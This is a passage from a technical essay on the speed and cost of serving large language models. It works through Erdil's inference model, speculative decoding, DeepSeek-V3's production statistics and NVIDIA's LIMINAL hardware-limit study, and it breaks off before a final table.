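The square-root pattern is weaker evidence for Erdil's theory than it looks, because Pope and colleagues had already estimated "an approximately square-root relationship" from the same graph. The theory therefore explains a known pattern and did not predict a new one. The exact times in their text also differ a little from Erdil's. They report 28.5 milliseconds per token for the largest model with 8-bit weights, and 0.73 seconds for 64 tokens, or 11.4 milliseconds per token, for the middle one. The ratio is 2.5, while a square-root relationship would give almost 3.

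The toy formula predicts the absolute times less well than their growth. With the TPU's memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, 8-bit weights and a one-microsecond hop, it gives about 13 milliseconds for the largest PaLM model, less than half of what Pope and colleagues measured. Their 64 chips needed about 7 milliseconds to read the weights and, at a batch size of 64, about 4 for the arithmetic. That leaves some 20 milliseconds unexplained, or around 180 microseconds for each of the model's 118 layers. The volume of data can't account for much of that, since by their formula the feedforward layers' traffic would take about one millisecond per token. Fixed delays and software overhead are the more likely cause, which supports Erdil's explanation but suggests that one microsecond per hop was too optimistic for this system.

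In the PaLM experiments, going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cut the best time from 36.9 to 28.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.29 times, close to the 1.26 that the cube root predicts. PaLM also computes attention and the feedforward network side by side in each layer, which removes some of the exchanges. When the researchers computed them one after the other, as most transformers do, each step took 14% longer at a batch size of 512.

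For Nvidia chips, Erdil started from a speed of 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B. The square-root rule gives 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion, in line with the speeds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded for leading providers in 2024. Erdil's own toy model fits the rule less closely. It gives Llama 3 8B a maximum of 966 tokens per second, over four times as much as the 70B model, while the rule predicts three times. Llama 3 8B has only 32 layers, fewer than the fourth-root pattern predicts. Erdil warns against making too much of the agreement, because the toy model leaves out several effects that happen to cancel.

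### What the full model adds

Taken literally, the toy model makes the puzzle worse. At the optimal instance size, generating a token takes about three times as long as reading the weights. At the critical batch size, where reading and arithmetic take equally long, the chips therefore do arithmetic for about a third of the time. An operator could then run at the highest possible speed for about three times the lowest possible price. Erdil calls this result unrealistic and attributes it to the model's lack of a limit on network bandwidth.

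The amount of data that chips exchange grows with every request in the batch, unlike the size of the weights. Erdil calculates that for a batch of 100 and a model that represents each token with 10,000 numbers, sending the data adds 16 microseconds to each exchange between eight H100s, which is longer than the fixed delay. Fast service therefore requires batches smaller than the critical size, which leave the arithmetic units partly idle and make each token more expensive.

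He also made the cautious assumption that the chips can't read weights or calculate during an exchange. An operator could split each exchange into pieces and start work on the first piece while the others are in transit, but each piece would add its own fixed delay. Pope and colleagues nevertheless overlapped much of the communication with computation on TPUs, and optimizations of this kind made their system about 1.4 times as fast.

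For the fixed delays, Erdil replaced the one-microsecond hop with values from the code of NCCL, Nvidia's software library for exchanges between chips. If n chips sit in m machines, one exchange takes

$$6.8 + 1.2\left(\sqrt{n/m}-1\right) + 10\,\log_2\sqrt{m}\ \text{ microseconds}$$

The first number is the time needed to start any exchange. The second term covers hops inside a machine, and the third covers the much slower path between machines. For eight chips in one machine, the total is 9.0 microseconds, compared with 3.7 in the toy model. For 24 chips in three machines, it is 16.9 microseconds, nearly half of which comes from crossing between machines.

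Llama 3 70B needs 320 such exchanges per token, which take 5.4 milliseconds on 24 chips. Erdil also assumes that an H100 sustains only 75% of its listed memory bandwidth, so reading the 8-bit weights takes another 1.2 milliseconds. Together, these times give 152 tokens per second, the maximum he reports for ordinary decoding. The written model also includes about 4 microseconds to launch each multiplication, which would lower the result to about 127. The optimum of 24 chips is also only approximate, since the same formulas without the launch time give 156 tokens per second for 8 chips and 160 for 16.

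Attention also has to read the KV cache from memory. Most recent models save memory by letting several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, share one set of keys and values. With g heads per set and p bytes per number, attention performs at most 2g/p operations for each byte of cache it reads. In Llama 3 70B, g is 8, so with 16-bit numbers attention performs at most 8 operations per byte at any batch size. An H100 could perform roughly 300 in the time it takes to read a byte.

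With long contexts, reading the cache can therefore cost more than reading the model's weights. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, caches about 360 kilobytes per token of context. At 100,000 tokens of context, each new token in a request requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache, and the caches of about seven requests are together larger than the 244 gigabytes of weights. At two dollars per hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million generated tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache and reads about a sixth as much.

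### How many experts a batch wakes up

A mixture-of-experts model needs another correction, because the weights it reads depend on the batch size. Let s be the ratio of all experts to active experts. If each token picks its experts independently and evenly, it misses any particular expert with probability 1 − 1/s, and all b tokens in a batch miss it with probability (1 − 1/s)ᵇ. The average number of parameters that the chips read in one forward pass is then

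$$A + \left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{s}\right)^{b}\right)F$$

where F counts the parameters in all the experts, and A counts those that every token uses, mainly in the attention modules.

DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so s is 32. The chips read 3% of the expert weights for a single request, 22% for 8 requests, 64% for 32 and 98% for 128. They therefore read 20 times as many expert weights for 32 requests as for one. Small batches on such a model are fast but expensive, and batching reaches its full benefit only once nearly all the experts are in use. If the tokens in a batch tend to choose the same experts, the chips read less than the formula predicts. DeepSeek-V3 also has an expert that every token uses, which the formula doesn't cover.

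Placing different experts on different chips also requires less communication than tensor parallelism, in which every chip works on every token and each matrix multiplication ends in an exchange of data. The simplest form of tensor parallelism cuts matrices along one side only, so each chip has to handle the full set of intermediate results, regardless of the number of chips. Pope and colleagues cut the matrices along both sides, as in Erdil's grid, which makes the data per chip inversely proportional to the square root of the number of chips. They found that, for typical matrices, the grid works better above 16 chips. They also compared it with FasterTransformer, Nvidia software that used the simpler cut. Nvidia's system reached at most 46% utilisation when it divided the matrices among 16 chips and 33% with 32, while the grid still reached 44% with 64.

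Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and puts different experts on different chips. In each layer, the chips send every token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its experts, and those chips send back the results. A token with 8 active experts goes to at most 8 chips, whether the layer's experts are spread over 8 chips or 256. Adding chips beyond the number of active experts therefore hardly increases the traffic, though more of it crosses the slow links between machines. DeepSeek's engineers later calculated a speed limit from this traffic alone.

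Erdil's model uses expert parallelism as far as the number of experts allows, and only then adds other methods. It makes little use of pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips a different set of layers, because a request still has to pass through all the layers in order. Epoch AI concludes that the only practical reason to choose pipeline parallelism over running separate copies of a language model is to fit a large one into memory.

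### Speculative decoding

All of this assumes one token per forward pass. Speculative decoding removes that restriction. With a small language model as the predictor, it works like this:

1. The small model writes a draft of γ tokens, one after another, and the program records the probability q that it gave to each.
2. The large model processes all γ tokens in one forward pass, as it would process a prompt, which yields its own probability p for each.
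3. Starting with the first, the program accepts each token with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is larger than q. It stops at the first rejection and discards the rest of the draft.
4. In place of the rejected token, the program draws one from a corrected distribution: the large model's probabilities minus the small model's, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled up to 100%.
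5. If it has accepted the whole draft, it draws one more token from the large model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already computed.

The output has exactly the same probabilities as ordinary decoding. Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The small model drafts "yes" 80% of the time, and the program accepts three quarters of those drafts, so an accepted "yes" occurs 60% of the time. The program accepts every drafted "no", which occurs 20% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "yes" and draws from the corrected distribution, which contains only "no". The output is therefore "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, matching the large model, and the program accepts 80% of the drafts.

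If it accepts each token independently with probability α, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^{\gamma}=\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

*Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a performance study of speculative decoding on GPUs, gives this formula. Erdil's paper has γ where the exponent should be γ + 1, because his version of the procedure omits the fifth step. At 80% acceptance and four drafted tokens, the full procedure yields 3.36 tokens per pass and Erdil's yields 2.95, so he somewhat underestimates speeds with speculative decoding.

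Drafting also takes time. If one pass of the small model takes a fraction c of the time of a large one, *Beneath the Tokens* calculates the overall speedup as the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + γc. Llama 3 8B has a ninth of the 70B model's parameters, but c is well above one ninth because the small model has 32 layers to the large model's 80, and exchanges between layers take most of the time at high speeds. With Erdil's delays and both models on the same 24 chips, a draft pass takes about 2.3 milliseconds and a full pass 6.6, so c is 0.35. Drafting four tokens then makes decoding 1.23 times as fast by his formula and 1.40 times by the corrected one. His published results show a similar gain for the 70B model, from 152 to 189 tokens per second.

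A purpose-built drafter can do much better. *Beneath the Tokens* examines a system that drafts with a dedicated multi-token-prediction model, a small network that proposes several tokens ahead. If such a drafter took 5% as long as a full pass and kept the same acceptance rate, the gain would be 2.8-fold.

Erdil estimated acceptance rates from the token probabilities that commercial services return. The rates for pairs of Llama models were mostly between 70% and 90%, depending on the prompt and the pair. He found that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a fixed price per token. For Llama 3 70B, his text gives a gain of 66%, but his table of recommended configurations shows a gain of 38%, from 69 to 95 tokens per second at nearly the same price.

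The checking pass adds little time as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. *The economics of speculative decoding* argues that this condition holds less well in newer architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, the drafted tokens use different experts. By the formula for expert reads, checking four drafted tokens along with the current one makes a single DeepSeek-V3 request read almost five times as many expert weights as processing one token would. Compressed attention also uses some of the arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. In a batch of several hundred requests, the chips read nearly all the experts anyway, so the drafts add little reading but more arithmetic.

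### What the last bit of speed costs

Erdil's program searches over batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the model to find the cheapest configuration for each speed. The resulting curve, the cost-speed frontier, is almost flat at low speeds, where increasing the batch size further saves little, and almost vertical near the maximum speed.

The table gives the maximum speed for five models and the configuration Erdil expects a provider to choose for each. All figures assume H100s at $2 per hour, short contexts, and speculative decoding with Llama 3 8B at 80% acceptance. The maximum speeds also assume a batch size of 1. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, so Erdil used an unofficial description from 2023.

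| Model | Maximum speed (tokens/s) | Chips at maximum | Expected speed (tokens/s) | Price per million tokens | Chips | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 199 | 125 | 128 | $0.54 | 23 | 197 |
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
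| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 106 | 460 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |

In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3 has a maximum speed almost twice that of Llama 3.1 405B, despite having more parameters, because a single request requires reading only the active experts. It also reaches its top speed on fewer chips than it needs for a large batch, which requires reading all the experts.

Running 24 chips at two dollars per chip-hour for a single user at 189 tokens per second costs about $70 per million tokens. For Llama 3 70B, raising the speed from 107 tokens per second to the maximum of 189 therefore multiplies the price by about 260. Most of that increase comes from using a batch size of one. In the PaLM experiments, Pope and colleagues could raise the batch size to 64 during decoding with almost no loss of speed, so a provider could offer nearly the maximum speed at a small fraction of that price.

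Their measurements also cover two stretches of the frontier between speed and chip time per token. On 64 chips, the largest PaLM model ran 3.3 times as fast at a batch size of 64 as at 512, but used 2.4 times as much chip time per token. Steinhardt's k² rule predicts 1.8 times. The middle model ran 7 times as fast in its low-latency configuration and used 4.6 times as much chip time per token, while the rule predicts 2.6 times. The fast configurations used 8-bit weights and the slow ones 16-bit, which slightly favors the fast ones. Chip time per token therefore rose more with speed than the rule implies, even well before the steep end of the curve.

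To pick a provider's position on the curve, Erdil had to assume how much customers value speed. He assumed that a token's value is proportional to a power of its speed, so with an exponent of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. He found that an exponent of about 3 best matched the market in 2024, though the table of expected configurations uses 4. The expected speeds and prices therefore partly reflect the market data he used to choose the exponent, but the maximum speeds do not depend on it.

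The leading provider of Llama 3 70B offered a combination of speed and price beyond the model's frontier for ordinary decoding, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something similar, which would make the data consistent with the model. He also mentioned that providers might have written software for exchanging data between chips that is faster than NCCL, and either explanation could be right.

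### Beyond machines with eight chips

Erdil's comparison with older chips suggests that decoding speed has improved slowly. With 8-bit weights and ordinary decoding, Llama 3 70B reaches at most 105 tokens per second on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. Maximum speed therefore rose by 45% from the V100 to the H100, while memory bandwidth rose almost fourfold. Erdil left open whether this trend would continue in the next generation.

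The model's most outdated assumption is that a machine has eight chips. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems connect 72 chips through the same kind of fast links that used to join eight, so an instance of 24 chips no longer has to communicate between machines, which removes the slowest part of the exchange delay. The next table keeps Llama 3 70B at 8 bits on 24 chips, leaves out speculative decoding and launch times, and changes one assumption after another. Its last row uses the delay of 2.37 microseconds that *Every Microsecond Matters* measured between four GB200 chips. Four is close to the right number, because each exchange in the grid involves about five chips.

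| Hardware and software | Exchanges | Reading weights | Maximum user speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in three machines of eight | 5.4 ms | 1.2 ms | 152 |
| The same chips, all on fast links | 3.7 ms | 1.2 ms | 206 |
| With a B200's memory bandwidth | 3.7 ms | 0.5 ms | 240 |
| With exchanges of 2.37 µs | 0.8 ms | 0.5 ms | about 800 |

The larger group of linked chips raises the limit by a third, and faster memory adds a sixth. Better software for exchanging data between chips then more than triples it, although Erdil had assumed that nobody could eliminate NCCL's starting delay of 6.8 microseconds. At 800 tokens per second, the launch times that the table leaves out would become the largest part of the time per token. At 4 microseconds per multiplication, they add 1.3 milliseconds per token and halve the speed to about 400 tokens per second, so a provider also has to remove most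 of that overhead to get the full benefit of the better links.

The optimal instance size changes less than the speed does. Cutting the delay to a third roughly doubles the optimal number of chips, but raising memory bandwidth 2.4-fold, as in the move from the H100 to the B200, cuts that number by almost half.

NVIDIA's *At a given throughput target and latency requirement* (2026) reports that the GB300 NVL72 lowers the cost per token at every speed compared with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. NVIDIA is describing its own product, but the direction of the change agrees with Erdil's formulas. Large mixture-of-experts models should benefit especially. The 54 chips in Erdil's modeled setup for DeepSeek-V3 would have needed seven H100 machines, with much of the traffic between experts crossing the slow links between machines. The same number of chips now fits in one GB300 NVL72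 rack.

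## DeepSeek-V3: a network limit compared with a day of production

Erdil expected a provider to serve DeepSeek-V3 at about 116 tokens per second per user. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the model, served it at 20 to 22, according to its *Day 6*, a March 2025 overview of its serving system with statistics for one full day. Two months later, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how fast the same model could run if the network were the only limit. Developers rarely publish both a limit and a record of normal operation, so DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of how much capacity is lost between the two.

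### A large model with a small cache

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a machine with eight H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between the chips in a machine, to comply with export rules. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same architecture, and the company's statistics cover both models.

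*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), which presents a method for estimating minimum serving times, reports that 58 of the model's 61 layers contain experts. Each of these layers has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. For decoding, DeepSeek spreads one instance over 144 chips in 18 machines. Each chip holds two routed experts per layer and its own copy of the shared expert. This gives each layer 288 places for routed experts, and the 32 spare places hold extra copies. For prefill, an instance uses 32 chips, each with nine routed experts per layer.

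DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its KV cache, using multi-head latent attention. The model multiplies each token's list of 7,168 numbers by a trained matrix to get one short list, the latent vector, and stores only that in place of keys and values. All heads read the same latent vector. The chip can apply each head's matrices to the new token instead of to every stored one, so it never has to reconstruct the full keys and values.

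DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller cache requires more arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads together perform roughly 240 operations for each byte of cache they read, compared with at most 8 for Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's attention software for the H800 can read 3,000 gigabytes per second or perform 580 trillion operations per second, a ratio of 193 operations per byte. Attention therefore keeps both the memory and the arithmetic units busy, so the operator can't fit it into idle capacity in either.

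### The network limit

Zhao and colleagues assume that each chip holds a single expert per layer, which leaves it as little as possible to read and calculate. In each layer:

1. A chip has a batch of 32 tokens, one from each of 32 requests.
2. It sends each token's list of about 7,000 numbers to nine experts (eight routed and one shared), at one byte per number.
3. The experts send their results back at two bytes per number.

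Each chip has its own network connection, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. The two exchanges together take

$$\frac{(1+2)\times 32\times 9\times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{50\times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes/s}} = 121\ \mu\text{s}$$

To avoid waiting for the network, the chip alternates between two such batches, doing the arithmetic for one while the other is in transit. But both batches use the same connection, so each layer takes at least 242 microseconds. For 61 layers, that comes to 14.76 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second. The calculation rounds the list length down from 7,168 and counts three layers that have no experts, but these simplifications nearly cancel.

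The chips in one of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks can send each other data at 900 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the same formula gives 6.7 microseconds for the two exchanges and 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues describe this figure as purely theoretical.

The limit of 67 tokens per second per user assumes 64 requests per chip. Generating each token requires 11.5 megabytes of traffic (3 × 9 × 7,000 × 61 bytes), so a connection of 50 gigabytes per second can carry about 4,340 tokens per second, however many requests share it. With 16 requests per chip, each user could receive up to 271 tokens per second if the exchanges had no fixed delay. The calculation is therefore more useful as a limit on system throughput than on user speed.

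### What the limit leaves out

Most of the omissions make the real system slower:

- Network connections don't reach their rated speed. Zhao and colleagues themselves use 40 gigabytes per second as the effective figure elsewhere, which would lower the limit to 54 tokens per second. *Think Before You Grid-Search* relies on measurements from its own cluster, because no meaningful data-sheet value exists for the effective speed of these exchanges.
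- Each exchange has a fixed delay. Even a 64-byte message takes 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds over the InfiniBand network that DeepSeek uses.
- Attention takes longer as the context grows. Zhao and colleagues write that it typically dominates the running time in practice, so the chip can no longer hide it behind communication.
- Other traffic competes with the exchanges. Moving KV caches from the host computer's memory to the chip can fill the connection that the network card also uses.

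The fixed delay matters much more on a GB200 rack. Zhao and colleagues measured a delay of 3.3 microseconds for a tiny message between chips in one machine. Adding that delay to every exchange would double the communication time and cut the limit from 1,200 to about 600 tokens per second.

Memory would also lower the GB200 figure. A rack has only 72 chips, so each must hold three or four experts per layer instead of one. With 64 requests per chip, every step uses nearly all the experts, so the rack must read the full 671 gigabytes. At 8 terabytes per second per chip, this takes 1.2 milliseconds, longer than the 0.82 milliseconds for communication. Even with a perfect network, one rack could therefore give each user at most about 860 tokens per second at this batch size.

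Some omissions have the opposite effect. DeepSeek keeps a copy of the shared expert on every chip, so each token is sent to eight experts instead of nine. DeepSeek was also testing smaller number formats for the results the experts send back. The model can also draft one extra token per step through multi-token prediction. It accepts 80–90% of these drafts, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast in practice. But drafting can't raise the network limit for a fixed number of requests, because each request then sends data for two tokens per step and gains only 1.8.

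The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a model developed by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, gives a fuller estimate for DeepSeek-V3. It assumes 128 chips with 96 requests each, one drafted token per step and an effective network speed of 40 gigabytes per second. In each layer, the exchanges take 826 microseconds, attention 471 and the experts' arithmetic 77. If most of the arithmetic runs during communication, the minimum is 30 milliseconds per token, or 33 tokens per second. Meituan puts DeepSeek-V3's actual performance at about 64% of this limit.

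### One day in February 2025

DeepSeek's statistics cover the period from noon on February 27 to noon on February 28, 2025, Beijing time. The service used 226.75 machines on average and 278 at the peak, each with eight H800s. It received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The average context during decoding was 4,989 tokens. A machine assigned to decoding produced about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip.

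At 20 to 22 tokens per second per user, each decoding chip was serving 84 to 93 requests at once. The whole service generated an average of 1.94 million tokens per second, which corresponds to about 93,000 requests in progress. About seven decoding instances handled all of them, so the number of "copies" depends heavily on whether a copy means an instance or a request in progress.

The next table lists output per chip, from the network limit down to the average over the day. It includes a profile, which is a short recorded run that DeepSeek published separately. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a competing system, compares that profile with the production figures.

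| Basis of the estimate | Output tokens/s per chip | Share of network limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network limit at 50 GB/s | 4,340 | 100% |
| Network limit at 40 GB/s | 3,470 | 80% |
| Meituan's fuller limit | 3,200 | 74% |
| DeepSeek's recorded run | 2,325 | 54% |
| Decoding chips in production | 1,850 | 43% |
| All chips in use, including prefill | 1,070 | 25% |
| All chips needed at the peak, averaged over 24 hours | 870 | 20% |

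A forecaster who multiplied DeepSeek's peak number of chips by the network limit would therefore overestimate the day's output fivefold.

### Large batches and uneven experts

User speed fell further below its limit than throughput did. The limit of 67 tokens per second is 3.2 times the actual speed of about 21. Serving about 88 requests per chip instead of 64 accounts for a factor of 1.4, and lower throughput accounts for the remaining factor of 2.3.

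DeepSeek needs large batches because each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. With 88 requests per chip, a decoding instance serves about 12,700 requests, in two alternating batches of about 6,300 each. This is close to the critical batch size of 5,700 calculated earlier from the model's parameter counts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also finds that output per machine rises as more machines share the experts.

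The compressed cache makes such batches possible. At the day's average context length, 88 requests need 31 gigabytes of cache per chip. In Llama 3.1 405B's format, the same requests would need 227 gigabytes, almost three times the chip's memory.

Tests of Huawei's system, which runs R1 on the company's Ascend 910 chips, suggest how much output DeepSeek would have lost by generating text faster. With 96 requests per chip, each user received 20 tokens per second and each chip produced 1,943. With 24 requests, users received 41 tokens per second and a chip produced 974. With 8 requests, the speed rose to 67 and output fell to 538. Making the model 3.3 times as fast therefore took 3.6 times as much chip time per token. Under Steinhardt's k² rule, chip time per token rises only with the square root of the speed, so it would have been 1.8 times as much. The tests assumed that 70% of drafted tokens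 were accepted, and the chips had a faster network than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek chose the slow, cheap end of this range. *FlatAttention* (2026), a hardware study, gives 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second, as the usual target. At $2 per chip-hour, decoding cost DeepSeek about $0.30 per million tokens, compared with $1.10 in Erdil's configuration, which was more than five times as fast. Either DeepSeek's users cared less about speed than Erdil assumed, or the company had too few chips to serve them faster.

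Uneven load also reduces throughput. Some experts are used more than others, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. DeepSeek uses the spare expert places to spread this load, and also balances the number of requests and the size of the caches across chips.

According to the Huawei comparison, perfectly balanced experts would increase the throughput of SGLang, an open-source serving program, by 18%, from 6,288 to 7,417 input tokens per second per H100. Huawei's own system would gain the same percentage. Both gains are projections for prefill, so they are only a rough guide to decoding.

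DeepSeek's production throughput was 80% of the recorded figure for decoding but only 51% for prefill. The recorded run may have had nearly ideal balance, as the Huawei comparison suggests for prefill. Contexts were also about a fifth longer in production than in the decoding run, and real requests arrive irregularly and vary widely in length. The published data don't separate these effects.

### Chips for prompts and chips for the night

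Dividing the day's output by the average of 226.75 machines in use gives about 8,600 tokens per second per machine, far below the 14,800 that DeepSeek reports for decoding. The entire difference is due to machines doing prefill instead of decoding. Each prefill machine handled about 73,700 input tokens per second, so the day's 608 billion input tokens required an average of 95 machines. Decoding the output at 14,800 tokens per second required another 131. Together, prefill and decoding account for practically all of the machines in use.

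Prefill would have needed many more machines without caching. For 56% of the input tokens, DeepSeek reused results stored on disk from earlier requests. Each prefill machine processed about 32,200 uncached tokens per second, and at that rate, computing all the input would have taken 218 machines. The share of chips left for decoding therefore depends on how long prompts are and how often they repeat earlier text.

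Demand also varies over the day. DeepSeek uses all its serving machines during the daytime peak and reassigns some to research and training at night. The average number in use was 82% of the peak. If the reassigned machines had stood idle instead, output per machine would have averaged 7,000 tokens per second over the day, less than half the decoding figure.

The average of 226.75 already excludes the machines reassigned at night, so they don't explain the gap between 8,600 and 14,800. They do matter in estimates that start from the total number of chips a developer owns. A developer with enough chips for its busiest hour has spare capacity at other times, which it can use for training or for work that can wait. DeepSeek encourages customers to move some work to the night by charging less then.

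### The 545% margin

DeepSeek calculated that renting the chips would cost $87,072 for the day at $2 per chip-hour. Charging R1's prices for every token would bring in $562,027. The difference is 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue. The revenue is hypothetical, although DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025), the front page for its published software, lists the margin under "production data".

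According to the overview, actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. The calculation also counts only chip rental as a cost, leaving out salaries, research and model training, and it includes rental only for machines in use. If DeepSeek had to pay for all 278 machines around the clock, the margin would have been 426% even at full prices.

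The chip cost is more informative than the margin. It is $0.52 per million output tokens, including prefill, and DeepSeek would have covered it by collecting 15.5% of the hypothetical revenue. The figures therefore show that serving the model was cheap, but not whether the company made a profit.

### Later figures

Other teams soon matched or exceeded DeepSeek's throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100s that produced 22,300 output tokens per second per machine. That is about 50% more than DeepSeek's production figure, but the prompts had only 2,000 tokens and the test didn't have to serve a real day's demand.

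In September 2025, Meituan reported results from one of its deployment clusters for LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters that activates about 27 billion per token. On 128 H800s with contexts of 5,000 tokens, each chip produced 3,785 tokens per second when each user received 35 tokens per second. Output per chip fell to 2,205 tokens per second at 69 per user, and to 804 at 100 per user. These are steady-state measurements, so they compare better with DeepSeek's recorded run than with its daily average.

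Much of LongCat-Flash's advantage comes from having 28 layers instead of DeepSeek-V3's 61, so each token makes fewer trips across the network. Meituan calculates a limit of 16 milliseconds per token for 96 requests per chip and measured about 26, or 61.5% of the speed that limit allows. It attributes the gap to small operations and lost network bandwidth. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is similar, at 64%, which suggests that a limit including attention and realistic network speeds can predict performance in controlled tests to within a factor of two.

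On newer chips, user speeds are higher but remain well below the theoretical 1,200 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, a benchmark page on performance per dollar, covers speeds of 14 to 272 tokens per second per user for R1 on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. On the B200, a million tokens cost $0.66 at 78 tokens per second and $5.80 at 207. DeepSeek has since moved to V4 Pro, released in preview in April 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, it has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and accepts contexts of up to a million tokens. The throughput of the 2025 service therefore doesn't directly apply to V4 Pro.

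## Faster memory and links: NVIDIA's limit study and today's fast services

DeepSeek's service runs on chips that keep a model's weights in HBM, and Erdil models the same kind of chip. Davies and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers whose step-time formula underlies most of the calculations so far, asked how much faster decoding could become with better memory and links. Their performance model, LIMINAL, describes a chip only by its arithmetic speed, the size and bandwidth of its memory, and the delay when it exchanges data with other chips, so they could apply it to chips that nobody has built.

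### From HBM to a whole wafer

The study compares five designs. The baseline is a single 800-square-millimeter piece of silicon with HBM3e, the memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A B200 contains two such pieces, so 128 baseline chips are equivalent to 64 B200s, which is fewer than one NVL72 rack holds. The last column of the table shows how many chips it takes just to store the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits.

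| Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Capacity per chip | Chips needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 5 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 3 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 12 |
| SRAM only | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | about 790 |
| SRAM on a whole wafer | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 37 |

A wafer is the disc of silicon from which manufacturers normally cut many separate chips. A wafer-scale design leaves the pieces connected, so data can move between them without leaving the silicon.

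The step-time formula had a single term for communication, t_comm. Davies and colleagues calculate it as

$$t_{\text{comm}} = 3L\delta + P\sigma$$

where L is the number of layers, δ the delay of one exchange, P the number of pipeline stages, and σ the 0.1 microseconds it takes to hand results to the next stage. They count three exchanges per layer because they divide the context, the attention heads and the feed-forward network among the chips. For δ they assume 0.2 microseconds if fewer than 16 chips take part and 1.5 microseconds for larger groups, up to a maximum of 128. On the wafer, an exchange takes 0.8 microseconds. DeepSeek-V3 also has to wait for its busiest expert, which in a batch of 64 gets about three times the average number of tokens.

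These delays are optimistic for GPUs because they come from other fast hardware, such as chips that use CXL, a standard for linking processors and memory. With the best GPU software mentioned earlier, an exchange between only four GB200 chips takes 2.37 microseconds.

### Why faster memory stops helping

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it needs 378 exchanges for every token. On 128 baseline chips, the exchanges take 0.57 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 0.79, which allows 736 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues get 776 at a context of 4,096 tokens and 743 at 131,072. Their figures are slightly higher because they count a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes, 10% more than chip makers do.

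The next table gives their results for 128 baseline chips. System throughput assumes that the operator adds requests until the memory is full.

| Model | Context | Maximum user speed (tokens/s) | Maximum system throughput (tokens/s) | User speed at that throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4K | 2,100 | 822,000 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128K | 1,900 | 26,000 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4K | 776 | 337,000 | 28 |
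| Llama 3.1 405B | 128K | 743 | 16,000 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4K | 661 | 1,500,000 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128K | 657 | 112,000 | 41 |

A context 32 times as long hardly slows down generation for a single user, because the cache is still small compared with the weights. But it cuts the output of a full system by a factor of 13 to 32, because each request takes up more memory and fewer requests fit at once.

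The single-user figures for DeepSeek-V3 are too low because the calculation assumes the chips read all 671 billion parameters for every token, although one request uses only 37 billion. If the chips read just the active parameters and shared that work evenly, the limit would be about 2,500 tokens per second. NVIDIA has exceeded 1,000 tokens per second per user on Blackwell chips with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, using speculative decoding. When tuned for throughput instead, one server produced 72,000 tokens per second in total. Davies and colleagues' finding that no HBM3 system can reach 1,000 tokens per second on large models with long contexts is therefore more convincing for dense models than for mixture-of-experts models.

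The table below repeats the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B in groups of 128 chips with different delays, to show what faster memory adds. It leaves out the KV cache. It would take about six groups of SRAM chips in a pipeline to hold the model, but the extra stages add less than a microsecond per token.

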